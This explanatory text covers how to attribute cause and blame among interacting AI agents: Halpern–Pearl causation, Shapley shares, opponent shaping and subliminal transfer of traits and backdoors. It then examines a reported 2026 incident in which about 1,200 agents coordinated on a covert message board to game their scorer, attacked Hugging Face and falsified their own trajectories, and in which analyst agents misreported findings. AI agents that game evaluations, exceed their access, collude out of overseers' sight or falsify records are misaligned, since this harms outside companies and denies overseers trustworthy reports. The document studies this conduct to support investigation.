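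### The Halpern–Pearl definition

An actual cause is an event that counts as a cause of a particular outcome in a particular case, under a stated definition. The best-known definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and it applies the but-for test while holding some other variables in place. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions. Write X = x for the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

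1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some other value x′ and some set of other variables W held at values w, φ would not have happened: [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In Halpern's modified version, w must be the actual values of W. The original version allows other values, but requires that the outcome still happen when X keeps its actual value and W is set to w, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. If W is empty, both versions reduce to the but-for test.

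Under the original version, each independent approval is a cause. If Q had rejected the change, for example, P's vote would have decided the outcome, with two approvals if P approved and one if it didn't. The modified version doesn't allow us to suppose that Q rejected the change, because Q actually approved it. It counts each pair of approvals as a cause, and each single approval as only part of one, because the merge would have failed if both members of a pair had rejected the change.

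To handle the timed votes, the model needs variables for how the merge happened. Let E = 1 if P's and Q's approvals merge the change, and L = 1 if R's later approval completes the merge instead. In the real case, E = 1 and L = 0. If L is held at 0 and P rejects the change, there is no merge, so P's approval is a cause by itself. The same is true of Q's approval. R's approval is not a cause, because E stays at 1 whatever R does. Halpern uses the same method for two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where the second rock arrives after the first has broken it. Without E and L, the model would represent the timed votes exactly as it represents three simultaneous ones, so the choice of variables can determine who counts as a cause.

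The original version also produces some odd causes. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun and B doesn't shoot, but C shoots a prisoner with another gun. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it allows us to consider a case in which B shoots and C doesn't. The modified version doesn't count the loading as a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, only that a definition is useful.

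### Degree of responsibility

A cause can matter more or less. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count the smallest number of other changes, k, that would make the outcome depend on the event in question:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees don't add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

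For the three independent reviewers, one other vote would have to change before a reviewer's own vote became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the timed case, P's degree is 1 if the investigator may hold L at 0. Holding L at 0 means imagining that Q and R approve the change but the system fails to merge it. Chockler and Halpern allow an investigator to exclude situations like this as unreasonable, and P's degree then falls to 1/2.

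Now suppose the reviewers vote as in the first case, but Q and R don't examine the change and simply copy P:

P = 1, Q = P, R = P

The votes are the same as before, but P's approval is now a but-for cause, because all three would have rejected the change if P had. P's degree of responsibility is 1. Q and R each have a degree of 1/2, since either one's vote would have decided the matter if the other alone had rejected the change.

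### Shapley values

If the shares have to add up to the whole outcome, the usual tool is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Agents join a coalition one at a time, and each gets credit for the difference it makes on joining. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the outcome when the coalition is S, agent j's value is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ], summed over coalitions S without j

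Here n is the number of agents and |S| is the number already in the coalition. Calculating v(S) also requires deciding what agents *outside* the coalition do. For now, we assume that they reject the change, while agents inside follow their own policies. For each order in which agents join, the table shows whose arrival first causes the merge.

| Order of joining | Reviewers decide independently | Q and R copy P |
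|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q | Q |
| P, R, Q | R | R |
| Q, P, R | P | P |
| Q, R, P | R | P |
| R, P, Q | P | P |
| R, Q, P | Q | P |

When the reviewers decide independently, each is decisive in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. When Q and R copy P, they cannot get the change approved before P joins, because until then P rejects it and they do the same. P is decisive in four orders, so P gets 2/3 and Q and R get 1/6 each.

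These shares depend on the baseline, which is what agents do outside the coalition. Suppose they toss a fair coin instead of rejecting the change. The merge then has a probability of 1/2 with nobody in the coalition, leaving 1/2 to divide. If Q and R copy P, P adds 1/4 when it joins first and 1/2 in the other four orders, for an average of 5/12. Q adds 1/4 when P joins first and Q second, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/24. R's average is the same. Dividing these averages by 1/2 gives shares of 5/6 for P and 1/12 each for Q and R.

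One can also start from the recorded votes and ask who could have stopped the merge. The members of a coalition switch to rejecting the change, and everyone else's recorded approval stays fixed. Any two reviewers can stop the merge this way but no one can alone, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility. This holds even if Q and R were copying P, because fixing their votes removes the responses that made P important.

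| Baseline, when Q and R copy P | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reject the change | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Outsiders toss a coin | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Outsiders keep their recorded approvals while members reject | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the reviewers act independently, all three baselines give each of them 1/3 of the responsibility. A claim that P was "two thirds responsible" for the merge therefore means little unless we know the baseline and how the reviewers responded to one another.

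### Agents with partial information

Agents usually act on partial information. Triantafyllou and colleagues study actual causes in a standard model of this, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents act step by step and each observes only part of the world. They translate it into a causal model like the earlier loop of world, observation, memory and action, but with a separate memory for each agent and a separate chance term in each equation. An agent's memory, which they call its information state, is whatever its policy takes into account. As with any counterfactual, they keep the chance terms fixed when they change an action.

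Older definitions of causation give strange answers when agents respond to what they see. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and poisons it at the second only if it isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The but-for test therefore gives a joint cause of death: poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second.

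In another story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin sees which and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. Under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if the poison had stayed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

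The new definition starts with a minimal set of actions that would have to take particular values for the outcome to change, as in the but-for test. It then divides that set according to what each agent knew:

- An action is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information state in the imagined case as in the real one.
- If the agent's information state would have been different, the action is a contingency, meaning a background condition of the causal claim.

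In the first story, the cause is now the first poisoning, and the assassin's inaction at the second chance is a contingency. In the second story, only the assassin's action is a cause. The definition still gives an awkward result in the earlier story where the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. It counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, with the poisoning as a contingency.

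When Q and R copy P, the merge has two causes under the new definition: P's approval, and Q's and R's approvals together. Q and R are part of a cause because, if they had both rejected the change, they would have done so after seeing the same approval from P.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the way to calculate responsibility from causes. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the cause that gives an agent its highest score, whereas the new measures take a weighted average over all the causes. P gets 1 from its own cause and 0 from the other, so with equal weights its average is 1/2. Q and R each get 0 and 1/2, for an average of 1/4. Independent reviewers get 1/3 each. The new measures also stop an agent from lowering its score by being ready to do more harm. In the first story, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the assassin a degree of 1/2 but would give 1 to an assassin who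 would never have used the second chance, whereas the new measures give 1 to both.

The researchers compared the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid cards for prizes. For each of five deck sizes, they analysed 50 games that one team failed to win. In a typical game where that team played 12 cards, at least two of the 12 actions were part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition but only contingencies by the new standard. Under the but-for test, this was true of at least three. Correcting such differences changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the measure.

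The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but the test can't show that the new definition is right, because it scores the others against properties the new one was built to have. The researchers also knew every policy and chance term and searched exhaustively for causes. Even a five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency, and they considered only combinations of up to four actions.

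### Dividing the effect of one action

Suppose Q and R copy P, and an investigator wants to know how the effect of P's approval reached the outcome. If P had rejected the change, it would not have been merged. P's own vote wasn't needed, because Q's and R's approvals were enough, so the whole effect passed through Q and R. But their agent-specific effects, meaning the parts that pass through each one's responses, are both zero when measured separately. If only one of them switches to rejection, P and the other still merge the change.

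In later work, Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by applying the Shapley value to agent-specific effects. Agents in the coalition act as they would have after the changed action, while those outside repeat their recorded actions. If Q joins the coalition first, nothing changes until R joins and stops the merge. If R joins first, the roles are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each gets half of the effect. This is consistent with P's 2/3 share in the merge, because the halves divide only the effect that P's vote had through Q and R.

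The researchers tested the method on the simulated sepsis treatment described earlier. From 600 failed treatments, they selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent. The formula guarantees that the Shapley shares add up, but they still depend on the same untestable assumption about chance and on holding outsiders at their recorded actions.

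### When agents depend on one another

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects actual causes with what a group of agents could have prevented, given how the others would act. P could have prevented the merge alone if Q and R were copying, but if the reviewers had acted independently, it would have taken two of them. The analysis covers only "strongly recursive" models, in which the arrows never form a loop, so it excludes agents that depend on each other. Halpern's paper has a similar restriction.

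Suppose the three reviewers could see one another's votes and revise them until they agreed. Labeling each vote with its round would remove the loop, as before, but would make the search for causes much larger. Over ten rounds, three reviewers cast 30 votes, which allow more than a billion combinations of approvals and rejections. An investigator could instead treat each reviewer's whole policy as one unit, which leaves only eight coalitions to test, but would not learn which round mattered.

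### A million accounts

Even with one unit per agent, 20 agents form more than a million coalitions. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids trying them by using the Aumann–Shapley value, which brings in all the agents at once, a little at a time. Suppose f is a score for the whole group, z(i) is a number describing agent i, and b is the baseline. Agent i's share is:

φ(i) = (z(i) − b) × ∫ ∂f/∂z(i) dτ, with every agent at b + τ(z − b) as τ goes from 0 to 1

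The method follows the group from baseline to full activity and adds up how sensitive the score is to each agent along the way. Suppose two agents have activity levels of 2 and 3, and the score is the square of their total. With a baseline of zero, the agents get 10 and 15 of the final 25, or 40 and 60 per cent. With a baseline of 1 for each agent, the score rises from 4 to 25, and they get 7 and 14 of the 21-point increase, or 33 and 67 per cent. The researchers use a zero baseline. They report that starting from the population average hardly changed the ranking of agents, but the shares can change even when the ranking doesn't, as in this example.

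The main test used real accounts rather than AI agents, with data on 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. Each account was described by the logarithms of its number of followers, its number of posts on a topic and the number of replies those posts received. With one measure of a topic's "heat", the calculation took about 9 milliseconds for a million accounts, while estimating the ordinary Shapley value from 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes. Earlier work of this kind had covered at most about a thousand agents.

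The researchers then compared the full population with panels of 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5 per cent, which they consider a plausible stand-in for how small studies choose agents. For a technology topic called Mythos, the shares of heat were:

| Accounts, by number of followers | Full population | Panels of 100 visible accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% |
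| Remaining 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% |

The top tenth got about 48 per cent of the credit in the small panels, twice its share in the full population. The top 1 per cent got too much credit in all 20 combinations of five topics and four group scores. Selection seems to matter more here than panel size. Panels of 100 accounts chosen at random gave the top 1 per cent too little credit on Mythos, 0.8 per cent on average, and the researchers attribute most of the distortion to how they drew the panels. A study can't always correct its figures afterwards. If a group score is a plain average of separate contributions, a single multiplier brings the sampled accounts' shares into line with their shares in the full population, but no multiplier did so for the other three scores.

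The researchers state that a large share is not a claim of counterfactual causation. An account with many followers can get credit for a topic it never posted about because follower numbers enter the score. The method also doesn't account for who responded to whom. Given only the three reviewers' votes and a group score that treats them alike, it would assign 1/3 to each, even if Q and R had copied P. It is therefore better suited to describing which accounts make up a total than to finding whose action prompted the others.

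### Causal share and blame

An agent can have a large share in causing an outcome and deserve little blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

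Suppose P expects Q and R to approve whatever it approves, but thinks they are equally likely to be copying it or judging for themselves. P's degree of responsibility is 1 if they are copying and 1/2 if they aren't, so its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If P's instructions stated that Q and R copy its vote, an investigator could instead use what P *should* have believed, and its degree of blame would be 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who doesn't know a drug's well-documented side effects.

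Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their decomposition in a similar way. In the failed treatment whose effect they split between the agents and the patient's condition, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame if nobody could expect the clinician to predict the AI's responses. The other 26.5 per cent of the effect passed through those responses.

Knowledge is not the only thing that matters, though. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that Chockler and Halpern's measures leave out intention, the value of different outcomes and the alternatives open to the agent. Chockler and Halpern left out intentions and alternatives on purpose, and agree that moral judgments need both. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, object that a model with knowledge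 as its only mental ingredient conflicts with psychological research on how people assign blame. They base their own model on that research, which assigns different roles to four factors:

- Causation and coercion determine who is responsible. If a captain orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner and they aren't free to refuse, some or all of the responsibility moves to the captain.
- Intention and foreseeability determine how responsible that person is, and most theories give intention the larger role.

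Suppose the company had ordered Q and R to copy P's vote. With outsiders rejecting the change, Q and R would still have Shapley values of 1/6 each, but on this account much of their responsibility would pass to the company. P would deserve more blame if it had approved the change in order to wipe the records than if it had missed a subtle bug, but its Shapley value would be 2/3 either way. Mao and Gratch report that their model predicted people's judgments in experiments. They present it as a description of how people assign blame, so its success doesn't show that those judgments are fair.

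## Influence that works through learning

Suppose reviewer P's developer had trained it on months of Q's lenient reviews, and this training led P to approve the change that deleted the customer records. Q would then have affected the outcome before anyone had written the change. P need not have read any of those reviews when it approved the change, so tracing back through its messages would not lead to them.

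Replaying the run would not reveal Q's influence either, and the result would depend on which version of P the investigator used. Suppose these are the chances that P approves a faulty change:

| P's policy | Without a note from Q | With a note from Q recommending approval |
|---|---|---|
| March, before training on Q's reviews | 5% | 10% |
| June, when the records were lost | 40% | 60% |
| September, today | 5% | 15% |

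Suppose P received a note from Q. A replay with P's June policy shows that the note raised the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. A replay with today's policy shows that such a note would now raise it by 10 points. Neither replay shows that P's training between March and June raised the chance of approval with a note from 10 to 60 per cent. To find that effect, an investigator has to keep the note the same and change the policy. Even then, some of the 50-point increase may come from other things P learned in those months.

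### Putting policies in the diagram

Ordinary causal diagrams don't show such a change, because they include actions but not the policies behind them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds a "mechanism" node for each variable, which stands for the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. For an action, that rule is the agent's policy. An arrow into the policy node means that something changes how the agent tends to act, not just what it does this time.

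In their main example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that goes right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Now suppose an experimenter makes the left the likelier side, again with probability 0.9:

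- If the experimenter does this in a single trial and the mouse can't know, it still goes right, and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 0.30.
- If the experimenter does it in every trial, the mouse can learn to go left, and its chance returns to 0.70.

Moving the cheese therefore lowers the mouse's success rate by 40 percentage points if the mouse can't learn about the move, but eventually makes no difference if it can. As with the moderator who removed A's warnings, the effect depends on whether the agent knows about the change, and the mouse can learn this only from repeated trials.

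Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent only if it would adapt its policy when its actions began to affect the world differently. A trained model with frozen parameters usually fails this test, but the model together with its training process passes. So an investigator who experiments only on the frozen model will find nothing that changes its policy, however many trials they run.

Leaving policies out of a diagram can hide an influence completely. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user. In the ordinary diagram, the user's later opinions have no effect on the program's score, and an earlier analysis concluded that the program had no incentive to change them. But past clicks partly reflect how people's opinions shifted after earlier recommendations, so if developers fitted the user model to those clicks,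 the shift could affect the program's policy.

Policies need dates for the same reason that actions do. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. In their diagram, arrows run from its first choice and first reward to its second policy, which determines its second choice. They then simplify the diagram by removing the first round and merging the two policies into one. The simpler version shows what the program adapts to in general, but finding out whether a particular episode mattered requires the dated version. For the reviewers, the dated diagram would run from Q's spring reviews to P's June policy, and then to P's approval.

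### Calculating an effect on another agent's learning

In simple games, one can calculate how one agent's policy affects what another learns next. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use this calculation in a training method they call LOLA. Suppose one number, x, describes agent A's policy and another, y, describes B's. Write VA and VB for the total reward each can expect. An ordinary learner changes its policy in small steps that increase its own reward, so B's next step is:

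Δy = η × ∂VB/∂y

where η is the step size. The effect of A's policy on that step is:

∂Δy/∂x = η × ∂²VB/∂x∂y

This is zero unless A's policy changes how much B gains by changing its own. After B's step, A can expect a reward of about VA + Δy × ∂VA/∂y. A LOLA agent adjusts x to increase this amount, so it moves in the direction:

∂VA/∂x + η × ∂VA/∂y × ∂²VB/∂x∂y

An ordinary learner would use only the first term. The second term multiplies A's effect on B's step by how much a change in B's policy helps or hurts A. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, where x and y are long lists of numbers.

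The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. If both agents cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. When A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, B's expected reward is:

VB = −2 − y + 2x

A's cooperation makes a big difference to B's reward but none to what B learns. B always loses 1 by cooperating, so it learns to defect whatever A does.

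Now suppose they play two rounds. In the first, A cooperates and B cooperates with probability y. In the second, B defects, and A cooperates with probability x if B cooperated in the first round and defects if it didn't. Adding up the two rounds gives:

VA = −5 + 2y − xy

VB = −2 − y + 2xy

Let x = 0.6, y = 0.2 and η = 0.1. B's next step is 0.1 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.02, so its chance of cooperating rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If x had been 0.8, the step would have been 0.06. The extra 0.04 is the effect of A's more generous policy on what B learned.

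An ordinary learner in A's place would lower x, because ∂VA/∂x = −0.2. For a LOLA agent, the second term adds 0.1 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.28, which brings the total to +0.08, so the agent would raise x and reward cooperation more often. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term for the effect of x on how much B's step is worth to A, which is only −0.02 in this example.

To make the calculation, one needs:

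- the current parameters of both agents
- the way each agent's reward depends on both policies, or enough recorded play to estimate the derivatives
- B's learning rule and step size

If B's parameters are unavailable, A can fit a model of B to its recorded behaviour, but this works less well. In one of the games, agents collected coins of two colours. Each agent had its own colour and lost points when the other took a coin of that colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. With fitted models, they did so about 60 per cent of the time, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. Many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, so no amount of recorded play can identify the real ones.

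Foerster and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation. But the accuracy of LOLA's calculation depends on its assumption about how the other agent learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that the usual form of LOLA treats the other agent as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA.

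### Shaping other agents in 2025 and 2026

Opponent shaping means deliberately influencing what another agent learns, and the term applies even when both agents could benefit. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it with two copies of a small Gemma language model in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes and was rewarded for its total over all five, so it could benefit from moves that helped it only after the other copy had learned from them.

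In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1.00 per round each on this study's scale. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper got 3.96 and its partner only 0.10, because the partner kept cooperating while the shaper defected. Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating but each has a safer option. There, a shaper raised the average reward of both from 1.30 to 3.96.

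The comparison with runs between two ordinary learners is good evidence that the shaper changed what its partner learned. Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves was not enough to produce the effect. But they used one small model, two-player games and one-word moves, so it's unclear how much shaping would occur between larger models that talk to each other. The comparison also doesn't show which of the shaper's moves taught its partner to cooperate.

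Other researchers have tried to make shaping practical for larger systems. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that works with more than two agents and whose formula contains no second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would usually do. The method gives an agent extra credit for actions that benefit others if the agent's own recent actions have gone well for it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets other agents' beliefs instead of their parameters, but in more complex games its results depended heavily on the quality of its reward estimates. Both methods are for training agents, so an investigator who wanted to know which past action had changed a policy would still need something like the calculation above, or a comparison run.

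### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who read Q's lenient reviews could at least see how P might have learned to be lenient. Reading the data may not help in cases of subliminal learning, where a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. The usual experiment has four steps:

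1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, but how often depends greatly on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87 per cent of the time when training could change it only through a very small add-on, known as a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters also passed on the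 preference strongly.

These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. One concluded that subliminal learning occurs only because of adapters, and another that it requires a particular kind of training algorithm. Feng and colleagues found that neither is necessary if the student has enough different examples. For each set-up, they report the result at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so 87 per cent is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

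The student's preference therefore has at least two causes, the teacher's instruction and the training settings. An investigator who has the data but not the settings can't tell whether the teacher made any difference. Probably no single sequence is responsible either, since leaving out any one of the 25,800 would presumably change very little.

A shared starting model also matters. According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud's group claimed that transfer through numbers requires one, but Feng's group found weak transfer between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original, though it can cross between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In one such experiment, a teacher told to favour the United Kingdom answered ordinary requests,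 and filters removed any answer that referred to the country. Later work found that people and language models could often still identify the preference from the remaining answers, so the transfer between models may have come from faint clues in the text.

Agents that run on one model and later train on one another's logs share a starting model. It is less certain whether ordinary logs pass on traits that matter. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of a better ability to count letters, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack when working as an agent. It presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and notes that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences can also pass between models that process images, and that the transfer is stronger with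 more of the teacher's data.

Since reading the data may reveal nothing, the best test is to train two students in the same way, one on data from a teacher with the trait and one on data from a teacher without it. A single direct question could still miss the influence. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, yet they mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

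### What to keep from training

Attribution is possible later only if developers keep the right records at the time:

- every version of each agent's policy, with its dates, and a note in each trajectory of which version was acting
- the data used to train each version, including which agent produced each item, which version of that agent it was, and what filters removed
- the training settings, such as which parameters could change, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data
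- comparison runs in which the agents learned without contact

The version labels matter even for simple counts. Grimbly and colleagues warn that data collected under a mixture of policies can bias conclusions. Suppose an old version of P approves 10 per cent of faulty changes and a new version approves 60 per cent, and both ignore Q's notes. Each version reviews 100 faulty changes, but Q writes notes on 20 of those the old version reviews and 80 of those the new version reviews. Across both versions, P approves 50 of the 100 changes with notes and 20 of the 100 without. Without version labels, Q's notes would wrongly appear to raise the approval rate by 30 percentage points.

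A comparison run can show how much of a policy change came from one agent. With a note from Q, the June version of P approved faulty changes 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the March version. Suppose the developers take the March version and repeat the training that produced the June one, but replace Q's reviews with the same number from a neutral reviewer. If the resulting copy approves 25 per cent of faulty changes when it has a note from Q, then 35 points of the 50-point rise depended on Q's reviews and 15 came from the rest of the training. Deleting Q's reviews would be a less reliable test, because the amount of data can also affect what a model learns. The developers should also train several copies of each kind, since two training runs on the same data can produce different policies.

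This comparison still leaves out any influence that Q had through other agents. If R had picked up Q's leniency and P also trained on R's reviews, the copy would learn some of that leniency from R's reviews. To measure Q's total effect on P's policy, the developers would have to run the team again with a neutral reviewer in Q's place, collect new reviews from everyone, and train P on those. Running such a team alongside the original is easier than recreating it after an incident, when the other agents may have changed.

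## A real investigation: 1,200 AI agents on a message board

After a real incident, investigators must rely on existing records and often can't rerun anything. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their August 2026 report is a good test of how well the methods described so far work with more than a thousand agents.

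OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. From 8 July, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server, and about 1,200 used this message board. Many wanted to trick the program that would score their work, and wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers. On 11 July this led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents had taken part by the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

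### Linking messages to their writers and readers

The researchers mainly used a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 trajectories, which included the agents' written reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files. The board shows what agents posted, but only the trajectories show which agents read a post and what they did next.

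To connect the two, AI programs listed, for each portion of a trajectory, the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and the researchers matched the lists. A message counted as read only if the agent visibly did something with it, so the method can miss a post that changed an agent's behaviour without the agent commenting on it. The programs also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did. These scores are the programs' estimates of immediate effects, because nobody checked what the agent would have done without the message.

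The trajectories had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The ten times the researchers thought they knew were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. Known times tend to cluster, so these tests are weak evidence of accuracy in stretches that have few of them. The estimated order is usually reliable for actions an hour apart, but often not for actions a minute apart.

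To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI program search for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them and probably the right agent for another six. METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the collection includes a bit over 90 per cent of their activity on the board. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the true figures could plausibly be as low as 95 and 86 per cent. The check also can't show whether the collection is missing agents that read the board without posting, because it starts from posted messages.

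An earlier version of this check had shown that the first 285 or so trajectories, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack, contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They were also unreliable for estimating how common attacking was, because agents that had attacked were more likely to be included. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 trajectories, chosen only because the agent had used the board. Some of these were also in the first set.

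### Missing and unreliable evidence

Most trajectories are missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment was reset to an earlier state. Some also seem to end too early. In three of the 100 sampled cases, the message appeared on the board 30 minutes to 3.5 hours after the writer's trajectory ended.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages on the shared server, but some agents exchanged files through outside services. METR's searches suggest that these exchanges were a small minority of the communication. A trace through the main board could still be wrong if an important message was sent through one of those services.

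Agents had partly falsified at least 96 trajectories, the 7 per cent mentioned earlier. If these are spread evenly, a causal chain through five agents has about a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of including at least one. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, so most chains that include one would probably still be sound, but METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification.

The most serious weakness may be in the analysis. Many trajectories ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These analyst agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that this may have made the agents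 on the board look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. METR found no case of the analysts lying but isn't confident it would have noticed.

The investigators couldn't replay most of the agents, because those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have GPT-5.6 Sol, but replaying its decisions would have covered only about one agent in twenty. Nearly all their conclusions about why agents acted as they did therefore rest on records of the original run.

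### One coordinator and its assignments

One agent organised much of the work on the board. It arrived about ten hours after the board's founder posted the first message. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, and the founder sent it detailed notes. It then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from roughly 20 per cent at first to 5 per cent by 11 July. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that could be traced back to it.

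With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent, or about 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. The share is also weaker evidence of the coordinator's power than it seems, because an agent can be downstream of several coordinators at once. If each assignment has a 10 per cent chance of leading back to the coordinator, an agent that receives three assignments has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, chance of being downstream of it, and an agent that receives four has a 34 per cent chance. Ten equally active coordinators could each be upstream of 30 per cent of the agents.

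Being downstream also shows only that a route existed. Whether the coordinator caused what an agent did depends on which of the agent's choices we mean:

- **Trying to cheat.** The coordinator probably made little difference. Agents were sharing ways to cheat within hours of the first message, before it arrived.
- **Working on one project instead of another.** Here it probably did make a difference. Experiments to learn about the scorer had largely stopped after the morning of 9 July. The coordinator then put new agents in charge of them and told those agents to recruit others, and early on 11 July one recruit's experiment revealed part of how the scorer ran. However, many new agents joined the board on 10 and 11 July, so the work might have revived anyway.
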